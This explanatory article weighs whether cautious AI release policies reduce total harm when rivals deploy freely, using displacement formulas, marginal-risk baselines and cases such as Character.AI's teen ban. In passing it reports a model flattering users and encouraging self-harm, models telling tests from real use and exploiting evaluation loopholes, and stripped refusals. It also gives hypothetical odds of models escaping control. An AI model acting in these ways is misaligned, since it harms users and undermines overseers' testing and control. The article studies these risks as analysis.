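# The competitive cost of cautious AI assurance when rivals deploy freely

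## What is conservative AI assurance, and why might it fail to reduce risk?

Conservative AI assurance is a way of showing that an AI model is safe enough to release without relying on its developer to detect problems after release. The developer limits what it releases, who may use it and how capable it may be, so that the argument for safety holds even if misuse goes unseen. Because of these limits, the developer loses users, revenue and time, and leaves demand that other companies can meet. Some of those companies have weaker safeguards, which are the refusals, misuse filters, monitoring, access limits and protection against theft that reduce the harm a model can do. If the customers a careful developer turns away go to such a rival, total harm may fall by less than the developer hoped, or even rise.

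### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Formal safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from older safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start work on the system and maintain it until the system is retired, so what they learn from operating the system can confirm or undermine the argument.

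*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, the evidence, an argument for why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument is valid. The objective must concern the outcome, so a developer has to show that the system is safe enough, not just that it ran the best available tests. Conservative assurance operates through the scope, because a developer with limited evidence can narrow the stated use until the evidence covers it.

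AI companies have taken up the idea but cannot yet carry it out in full. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing its most advanced training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because each new level of AI ability brings unplanned complexity.

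### What a developer cannot see after release

Field evidence is the valuable information a developer gets from real use of a released model, including incident reports. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify the model's trained parameters. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies people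 had already downloaded.

The developer would also have had trouble learning of the fault, because a downloaded model runs on other people's machines, where the developer cannot see it. Users can switch off any filters that came with the model and, with some further training, remove its built-in refusals. Casper and colleagues note that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove refusals. The original developer learns of an incident with one of these copies only if somebody recognises the model and reports the incident.

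Paying customers can be just as hard to observe. A hospital or law firm with confidential data may have good reason to run a model on its own computers or buy a service that keeps no logs. The developer then has no conversations to search when something goes wrong. In this reference, "unmonitored deployment" means any use of a model that its developer cannot observe, whether because of a download, a customer's own machines or missing logs.

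Even full logs may reveal little about harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to start a car without the key. The user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which of its wires have to touch. Neither question looks alarming by itself, so a monitor that reads one conversation at a time will probably pass both. Tracing harm after it happens is harder still, because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed the application and the person who used it. Few incidents reach any reporting system, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that this makes it difficult to judge how well current safety practices reduce risk. A developer that hears of no incidents may therefore still have released a dangerous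 model.

### Arguing for safety without that evidence

Testing before release cannot be relied on to fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until the model is in use. A reassuring test score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, as is a year of deployment with few reported incidents.

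The developer is left to argue from facts it controls. It decides whether anyone outside holds a copy of the weights, knows which customers it serves and on what terms, and can choose how far below a danger level a model must score before going on sale. The argument in a conservative safety case is then roughly this: every copy of the model runs with the developer's filters switched on, the developer monitors every user, and if both safeguards fail, the model still cannot help much with a catastrophe because it falls well short of the skills needed to cause one. The last step matters most because it is the only one that still supports the case if the developer fails to notice any misuse.

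Some developers already reason partly in this way. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models had crossed such a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Conservative assurance also treats uncertainty about what happens after release as a reason to restrict a model.

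It does so with three measures.

- **Closed weights.** The developer keeps the model's parameters to itself and lets people use the model only through its own service or one it can oversee. This closes the gap that downloads leave, because the developer can still observe the model, repair it and withdraw it, provided nobody steals the weights.
- **No unmonitored deployments.** The developer turns down customers who want the model on terms that would hide its use. Somebody still has to look at the logs and recognise misuse in them, but this measure removes the cases in which there is nothing to look at.
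- **A capability margin.** The developer keeps a gap between a model's measured ability and the capability threshold. The gap allows for tests that understate what the model can do. It also allows for later improvement, since people go on finding ways to get more out of a finished model, for example by letting it use more computing power on each answer.

All of these precautions have drawbacks, and not only for the developer. Closed weights exclude small firms and public bodies that would have adapted the model to a neglected language or to medical note-taking. They also limit what safety researchers can study. Casper and colleagues point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released its R1 model, independent researchers could study a system close to the best of its time. Refusing to serve unmonitored customers hurts people with good reasons for privacy, and a wide safety margin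 means the company sells a less capable product than it could.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether conservative assurance reduces risk depends on whether we measure absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model, or from all models together. Marginal risk is the harm that one release adds to a stated baseline, such as a world that already has rivals' models.

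In a hypothetical example, criminals use existing AI models in 100 serious cyberattacks a year. A company then releases a new model, and criminals use it in 20 attacks a year. Fifteen of these would have succeeded with an older model anyway, while the other five would not have happened. The new model's absolute risk is 20 attacks a year, but its marginal risk is five, and the absolute risk from all models together rises from 100 to 105. By withholding the model, the company would avoid being linked to 20 attacks a year but would prevent only five.

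The result depends on the baseline, and there is no agreed baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether to compare against a world with no current AI systems, one with everybody's systems, or one with only competitors' systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) records that developers have used different baselines, including human performance. It also warns about baselines that move. If each new model is compared with the latest ones already on the market, ten successive releases can each add five attacks and pass as a small increase, while the total rises from 100 to 150.

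### The dispute

Hardly anyone denies that these restrictions make the careful developer's own model less dangerous. The disagreement is about the effect on everybody else.

Defenders of caution argue that it reduces risk directly. Outsiders cannot strip the safeguards from a model if they don't have its weights, and a criminal turned away by one company does not always find an equally good model elsewhere. Some will use a worse one or give up. Defenders also argue that caution sets an example. The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies can adopt a safety technique once its inventor publishes it, and a responsible practice attracts talented staff, which pushes competitors to match it. Amodei describes asking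 new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says that after a few such conversations those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is an executive's recollection about their own firm, and it is more relevant to practices that help with hiring than to ones that lose sales. Amodei does say that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

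Critics reply that demand remains when one company declines to meet it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to "less-cautious competitors". The market does not correct this by punishing careless developers, they explain, because much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Gaps in field evidence therefore put the careful developer at a disadvantage, because they force it to restrict its model while making it harder to trace harm to a rival that does not.

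A developer that loses customers loses income it needs to stay near the front of the industry. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues, and the cost has grown about three and a half times every year since 2020. The leading companies hold internal systems stronger than any available to the public, so a developer that can no longer pay to keep up loses the chance to do safety research on the models that most need it. Its example may also have less influence. Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

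AI companies now make the critics' argument themselves. When Anthropic softened its commitment to pause in February 2026, it cited the problem of one developer pausing while others carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post. These statements deserve some suspicion, because a company that would rather not restrict its products has an interest in believing that restriction would achieve nothing. But people without that interest hold similar views. Fortune (2026) reported that experts say no single company can credibly slow down by itself, because doing so would cede ground to less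 cautious rivals.

Some people who doubt that a developer should hold back alone still don't conclude that it should keep pace with its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to citing influence as a reason to stay in front. Mowshowitz argues that a company racing for the lead induces others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favouring a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the intention is serious. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

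## When does losing users to rivals cancel the safety gain?

Whether turning users away lowers total harm depends on how many of them switch to a rival and on how dangerous the rival's model is in their hands.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a developer turns away Q units of use, such as hours of conversation, and each unit would have caused an average harm of a. Harm from its own model then falls by Q × a. A share s of the lost use moves to rivals, where each unit causes harm b, and the rest disappears. The share s is the displacement rate. Harm from rival models rises by Q × s × b, so the change in total harm is

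Q × (s × b − a)

Refusing users reduces total harm only if s, the share of their use that moves to the rival, is smaller than a/b, where a is the harm per unit of use from the developer's model and b is the harm per unit from the rival's. If the rival's model causes twice as much harm per unit, refusal helps as long as less than half of the use moves. If it causes ten times as much, the limit is a tenth. Refusal can increase total harm only if the rival's model is more harmful than the developer's. If the rival's model is less harmful, refusal helps even when every user switches.

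The formula is only an illustration, and its inputs are easy to get wrong. The value of b has to describe the people who switch, not the rival's average customer. People who take the trouble to find another model may be heavier or more determined users than those who give up, in which case the rival's average harm per hour would underestimate b.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The same refusal can increase one kind of harm and reduce another. In an example with invented numbers, a company turns away a group of users who would have caused 100 units of accidental harm, for instance by following bad medical advice, and 100 units of harm through deliberate misuse, such as fraud.

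| | Accidents | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the company serves the users | 100 | 100 |
| Displacement rate (s) | 60% | 90% |
| Harm per unit at the rival (b) | 2a | 0.5a |
| Harm after the refusal | 120 | 45 |
| Change | +20% | −55% |

Ordinary users are less persistent, so only 60% of their use moves to the rival, but each unit of use does twice as much harm there because the safeguards are weaker. Nearly all the criminals switch, but the rival's model is less capable and gives them half as much help. If the two kinds of harm were equal at the start, total harm falls from 200 to 165. If accidents had caused more than 2.75 times as much harm as misuse, the refusal would have raised the total. A company with mostly ordinary customers could therefore reduce misuse and still increase total harm.

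The figure for misuse also assumes that the company's own safeguards would have stopped very little. That may be right for use it cannot monitor. Otherwise, moving users to a weaker rival model reduces harm only if the model's weakness prevents more harm than the company's safeguards would have. Suppose the company's filters would have blocked 90% of criminal requests, while the rival blocks none. Per 100 requests, the company would have allowed 10 units of harm. If 90 of those requests move to a rival model that is half as useful, they cause 45 units.

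There are reasons to doubt that 90% of criminals would switch. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine when a company could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without adding to total risk. That decision differs from turning users away, but it also depends on how easily people with bad intentions can go elsewhere. Such people may not know which model would help them most, and may choose a famous one over a more dangerous one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a company's online service to a model they must run themselves takes computing power and some skill. Both obstacles lower the displacement rate. Williams and colleagues also point out that a criminal may get more from two models together than from either alone. Taking one away would then prevent more harm than the formula predicts.

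### Keeping the users under safeguards

A developer can usually keep the users and add safeguards instead. If safeguards reduce harm to c per unit, keeping everyone causes Q × c of harm, while refusing them causes Q × s × b. Refusal therefore causes less harm only if s × b is below c.

In the table's example, s × b is 1.2a for accidents, so keeping those users is better even if the new safeguards achieve nothing, because the users would come to more harm elsewhere. For misuse, s × b is 0.45a, so keeping the users is better only if the safeguards prevent more than 55% of the harm. If the company cannot separate the two groups, it must add the two kinds of harm together.

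Safeguards also drive some people away. A case from outside AI gives an idea of how many. Louisiana requires pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, and Pornhub, the most visited of them, complied and stayed open there. Its traffic in the state fell by 80%, according to a Mashable report cited in Biometric Update's *Age assurance laws influence search*. Such losses make the choice between refusal and safeguards matter less, but they need not change which is better. If people who leave because of safeguards switch to rivals at the same rate as they would have after a refusal, they cause the same harm elsewhere either way, and the choice affects only the people who would have stayed. If safeguards drive away 80% of use, the gain from choosing correctly is a fifth as large.

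A developer that cannot detect incidents does not know c and has good reason to assume that it is high, which favours refusal. It doesn't know s or b either, because its records show that a customer stopped using the model but not where the customer went. If it assumes the worst about its own service but ignores what happens elsewhere, it will refuse too often. To be equally pessimistic about both, it would have to assume that everyone switches, and then refusal is better only if the rival's model is less harmful than the developer's own model under safeguards.

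### Character.AI's younger users

The clearest AI case of displacement comes from Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters created by other users. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

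Smaller companies quickly went after the users whom Character.AI had turned away. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and developers who advertised there. Dennis Colley launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026 and said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said the app's core users were roughly 16 to 25. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it.

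Several of these services were probably more dangerous for a teenager than Character.AI. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. Some offered characters built around incest or self-harm, including one seeking a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter, an app by Minh Luong, let users connect models that had been stripped of their safety training. Campo could read every conversation on Seewa AI, although the site told users their chats were encrypted. In the formula, b was probably well above a, so even a modest displacement rate could have cancelled the benefit for the teenagers who would otherwise have stayed.

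But nobody in the Bureau's investigation measured that rate. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, about $100 a month in revenue and no evident way of telling how many users had come because of the ban. OpenCharacter had 100,000 users by Luong's count, and he said they began arriving from Character.AI communities almost immediately, but the app collected no data on age. Character.AI had millions of users, and the Bureau doesn't say how many were minors. The Bureau also looked for apps that were gaining users, so its reporting could not show how many teenagers stopped using such apps altogether. The reporting does establish that some users moved to other apps, and that some of those apps were worse.

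Some teenagers may have stayed on Character.AI after the ban by posing as adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, notes that weak enforcement made it easy to sign up with a false age. A 15-year-old who does this presumably gets the adult version, without the restricted chat or the two-hour daily limit that eSafety lists for teenagers. The displacement rate does not count these users, but the ban may have put them at greater risk.

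### How readily AI users switch

Economists call the displacement rate the diversion ratio, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) offers some of the first evidence on it for language models. Fradkin used daily records for the three months to 11 April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but there was no obvious change in the use of comparable models from other companies. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, demand for it rose quickly, with no matching fall in demand for other cheap, fast models. Fradkin concludes that some releases expand the market and that customers do not treat models as interchangeable.

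If a new model attracts new use, some of that use might disappear when the developer withdraws the model. This inference is weak because people who have lost a tool have more reason to look for a substitute than people who have just gained one. Fradkin also found that popular coding and chat apps on OpenRouter each used several models, so they could have replaced a missing one easily. Businesses in general may be less flexible. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a growing share of firms used more than one model, but that most still concentrated their use on a single one. These studies cover ordinary demand in the 2025 market, not customers whom a developer has turned away.

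### Two studies of pornography websites

Better measurements exist for pornography websites, where some large sites have restricted access while close competitors have not. These cases show how people behaved when a popular online service became unavailable, but they are analogies, and the percentages may not carry over to AI.

Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. Pornhub responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors, including adults. Its two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracks the browsing of about 550,000 American internet users through this period. It compares devices in each state Pornhub blocked with devices in states where the site remained available, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after. This comparison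 removes nationwide changes unrelated to the laws.

Before the blocks, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest sites. About half of that time was on sites that never restricted access, and the laws gave those visitors no reason to change anything. The other 2.39 minutes were on sites that did restrict it. Brown and colleagues estimate that this time divided as follows:

- 1.41 minutes, or 59%, stayed on the restricted sites, mostly because people used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a visitor's location.
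- 0.49 minutes, or 21%, moved to sites that ignored the law.
- 0.49 minutes, or 21%, disappeared.

Half of the time that people actually stopped spending on the restricted sites therefore went to competitors, a displacement rate of 50%. At that rate, a restriction lowers total harm only if the competitors are less than twice as harmful per minute as the restricted sites. People who got round the block do not affect this break-even point if they cause the same harm as before.

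Workarounds would matter a great deal to a developer's safety case. If a company blocks a group of users and then argues that its model is safe because they are gone, more than half of their use could in fact be continuing. They might get around the block with a false age or a foreign account, as Pornhub users did with VPNs.

Brown and colleagues could not observe VPNs directly, so they inferred VPN use from the time people continued to spend on blocked sites. Their data leave out private browsing and come mostly from desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on phones. The panel includes only adults, and the indirect evidence about teenagers conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut their total use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But desktop use fell more in homes with children than in homes without.

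An earlier episode more closely resembles the case of a developer that restricts what its product will do. In December 2020, after the New York Times reported allegations that Pornhub hosted non-consensual videos, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments. The site removed every video from an unverified source, about 80% of its library, while its competitors kept their unverified videos. *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared daily traffic across websites and countries before and after the removal. Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month, and much of the lost traffic went to competitors. Over six months, visits to large competitors rose by 10% and visits to small fringe sites by 55%. In slides about the study, the researchers describe those fringe sites as mostly infringing copyright and often malicious.

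These percentages do not give a displacement rate, because they start from different totals. A site with a million visits that grows by 10% gains more than one with 100,000 visits that grows by 55%. The least regulated sites in the study did grow fastest, and search engines sent many people to them. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful movement to sites outside the largest 25, possibly because the later restrictions left XVideos and XNXX fully open and visitors had no need to look further. The harm from displacement may therefore depend more on the nearest acceptable substitute than on the worst site available. For a developer, b should describe the model its former users are most likely to choose, which need not be the most dangerous one on the market.

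### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. This is reasonable for bad health advice but not for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping, and note that a second model like it could double the probability. If the danger comes from the model's existence rather than how many people use it, losing customers to a rival changes little, because the rival's model has its 1% chance with or without them. The careful developer reduces the total risk only if it makes its own model safer or does not run it.

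This comparison also omits lost income. If each unit of use would have paid for safety research that prevents r units of harm elsewhere, refusal lowers total harm only if s × b + r is below a. The value of r is hard to estimate, and it may be close to zero for a company that spends little on safety. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how hard it is to trace financial trouble to caution. The company filed in October 2026, less than a year after it barred minors from open-ended chat, and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). But it said in court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The ban may have reduced its income, but the bankruptcy is not evidence that the ban ruined it.

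Finally, the formula treats b as fixed, although rivals may change their behaviour when a competitor holds back. They could use the extra income to build stronger models, or feel less pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the second possibility, but for the pace of research rather than the loss of customers. When one laboratory in the model almost stops its research, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their resources, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every laboratory.

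## Does a rival's riskier model make one's own caution pointless?

Even a developer that keeps its users can choose to lower its safeguards to a rival's level. The usual justification is that anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the rival, so strict safeguards on one's own model prevent little harm. The strength of this argument about marginal risk depends on the kind of harm and on what the developer compares its model with.

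### Measuring marginal risk

The best-known method comes from the debate over open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging how much a model adds to a particular kind of deliberate misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without the model.
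3. Establish what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt, for instance by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The second and third steps distinguish this from an ordinary test of a model's abilities. A model that gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens looks alarming in a test, but it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Finding the information also may not be the hard part of an attack.

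Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used tools for this for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no known evidence that criminals had automated the search with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made these possible, but open-weight image models let people without any skill produce them, could be adapted to depict a specific person, and ran on a phone or laptop. Several incidents had already harmed people.

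These verdicts can go out of date. The 2024 verdict on software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. OpenAI has since slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so anyone who wants to rely on that verdict would need to repeat the analysis for current models.

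The evidence was also thin, because six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined were missing part of the analysis. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open weights had increased the danger. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. A company may therefore describe a model's marginal risk as low when nobody has measured it.

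The method covers only known forms of deliberate misuse, not AI takeover or dangers that nobody has yet thought of. It therefore cannot justify weaker safeguards against accidents or loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues note that it is also not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

### The choice of baseline

The fourth step requires a comparison, and the result can change completely depending on the baseline. Suppose that novices using a new model complete 60% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task. The other figures in this table are also hypothetical.

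| Baseline | Steps completed | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks, without AI | 20% | 40 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 30% | 30 points |
| The developer's own previous model | 55% | 5 points |
| A rival's current model | 62% | −2 points |

The developer could truthfully report that its model triples what novices can do, or that it adds nothing to what they can already get from a rival.

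Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which type they used. Some researchers explicitly choose a pre-AI baseline. Bakker and colleagues (2026), for example, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

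A pre-AI baseline shows how much danger AI has brought, while a comparison with rivals comes closer to showing what one company could change by holding back. The comparison with rivals can still mislead, though, because a new model usually joins rival models on the market rather than replacing them. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing an AI system with the process it is about to replace. If the new system is no more dangerous than the old one, overall risk has not risen, because the old one is gone. But a rival's model stays on the market after a company releases its own, so total risk may rise even if the two models are equally dangerous.

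### The case for matching a rival

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication, when discussing marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both justified this by arguing that once another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, their own safeguards make less difference to the total risk.

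This argument has some merit. Safeguards take staff time and computing power, they delay releases, and misuse filters sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers. If a filter only sends a would-be terrorist to another website, it prevents no harm, and the company could have spent the money on a measure that works. Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning makes intuitive sense. They also suspect a commercial motive, although none of the policies mentions one, and they point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

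A safety case should show that a system is safe enough, but pointing to a rival's riskier model shows at most that the system makes a dangerous situation only slightly worse. That could be true of a model that helps someone kill thousands of people.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to this change of standard in the blog post *marginal risk is bs*. Krueger imagines a virus laboratory so poorly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make the staff's conduct any more acceptable. People in biosecurity do sometimes judge a laboratory by how much risk it adds. Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working with a virus may seem to add relatively little risk if several already do so, but those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight. The analogy also fits some AI risks better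 than others. A second careless laboratory could cause another pandemic, but a second model may add nothing for a terrorist who already gets all the help they need from the first.

### What a company would have to show

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to justify matching a rival's safeguards needs to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

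Companies find it hard to judge how risky even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on public statements, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Developers have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help.

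A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous can play safe by assuming that it is. But if it assumes the same about a rival's model, it gives itself a reason to lower its own safeguards. To be cautious, it would have to assume that the rival's model is not dangerous until it has good evidence otherwise.

The rival's safeguards are harder still to assess from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and a model's behaviour does not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers could reliably judge a competitor's safeguards, since developers appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own. Under competitive pressure, a company that wants to cut costs also has a motive to believe that its rival is less careful.

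If a company were 80% sure of each of the three points, and the chances of error were independent, it would have only about a 51% chance of being right about all three.

The third point also requires the company to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, and which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, without causing one. The safety frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed did not explain how companies would do any of this. A developer that cannot see incidents after release would also have trouble finding out that it had been wrong.

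### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

How much a company's caution matters depends on the displacement rate, the share of attackers it refuses who get equally good help from a rival. If a careful company refuses 100 would-be attackers and 90 of them get that help, lowering its safeguards to the rival's level raises the number helped from 90 to 100, an increase of 11%. At a displacement rate of 50%, the number would double from 50 to 100. Lowering the safeguards is harmless only if everyone the company refuses would otherwise have found equivalent help elsewhere and attackers gain nothing by combining the two models.

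With accidents, the argument fails for a simpler reason. People who get bad medical advice from a chatbot were not looking for a dangerous model, and most would not have gone to the rival for the same bad advice. Suppose two companies have a million users each. The careful company's model seriously harms 10 of its users a year and the rival's harms 50. If the careful company adopts the rival's safeguards and its model also starts harming 50, the total goes from 60 to 100. The 40 additional people harmed are all users of the careful company, who previously faced much less risk. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mental health crises and assistance with suicide. They think it may also apply to structural risks, which arise when AI changes the systems and incentives around it.

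Loss-of-control risk can also add up across models. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a rival's model has a 1% chance of escaping control, while a careful company's safeguards keep its own model's chance at 0.1%. The chance that at least one escapes is about 1.1%. If the careful company accepts the same risk as its rival, that chance rises to almost 2%. Escaped models could make matters worse by exchanging code or amplifying each other's harmful behaviour.

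That calculation assumes that the two models fail independently. Krueger acknowledges that they may not, because all the developers use similar technology. In the extreme case, the careful company's model would escape only if the rival's model did too, and the chance of at least one escape would stay at 1% whatever the careful company did. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so the careful company's safeguards still reduce that chance, but by less than they would if the failures were independent.

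### When several developers could each cause the same harm

Marginal reasoning gives its strangest results when each developer poses a large danger. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines three companies, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. The first system built has a 10% chance of being safe, and if it is, it prevents later disasters. The probability of catastrophe is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two companies, so the third company adds only 2.9 percentage points.

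Each of the three companies can therefore correctly say that its presence adds less than three percentage points, but these contributions add up to less than nine of the 89 points. The other 80 are not counted in any company's marginal risk, although the danger would disappear if all three stopped. For a company acting alone, the example supports the critics of caution, because its withdrawal would achieve little. It also shows that a regulator could not estimate the total by adding up what each company reports. The commenter points out that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination, and that with more companies, one is more likely to defect.

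Courts have faced a version of this problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, so all five owners might escape liability. Some jurisdictions hold each of them liable instead.

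In England, for example, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted in 2002 that an employer could be liable in such cases for materially increasing the risk of the disease. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court applied the principle to an employer whose negligence had raised a worker's risk by 18%. The court rejected the employer's argument that it should be liable only if it had at least doubled the risk.

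It is unclear whether courts would treat AI developers the same way, since judges made this exception for a disease whose exact cause is unusually hard to prove. But a developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so may not be able to defend itself in court by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. It may even be in a worse position than a company that never had the safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that the developer acknowledged the risk by introducing them, which makes it hard to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

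### How small steps accumulate

Even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly, total risk could keep rising. Suppose each company may release a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. Three companies take turns, and each releases four models a year, every one as dangerous as the limit allows.

| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
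|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 12 (one year) | 5% | 80% |
| 24 (two years) | 5% | 223% |

No company has broken the rule, but after two years the most dangerous model is more than three times as dangerous as the most dangerous one at the start. If the limit had been 20% above a fixed baseline, the fourth release would have exceeded it.

Krueger adds that a company can get around a limit on marginal risk by increasing risk in smaller steps. A model that is 20% more dangerous would fail the 5% test, but the company could reach the same level in four releases that each pass. A limit on the increase per month would stop this, but Krueger has not seen anyone propose one. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry, because ten companies that each add 1% a month add about 10% between them.

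Safeguards can also weaken suddenly if every company measures itself against its competitors, because the least careful one can then set the standard for all of them. One company could release a dangerous model with few safeguards, and the others could lower theirs within months to avoid a commercial disadvantage. Williams and colleagues consider this possible unless a government or regulator steps in. A company can promise to remain somewhat more careful than its worst rival, as OpenAI has done, but this only slows the decline and doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards.

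### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

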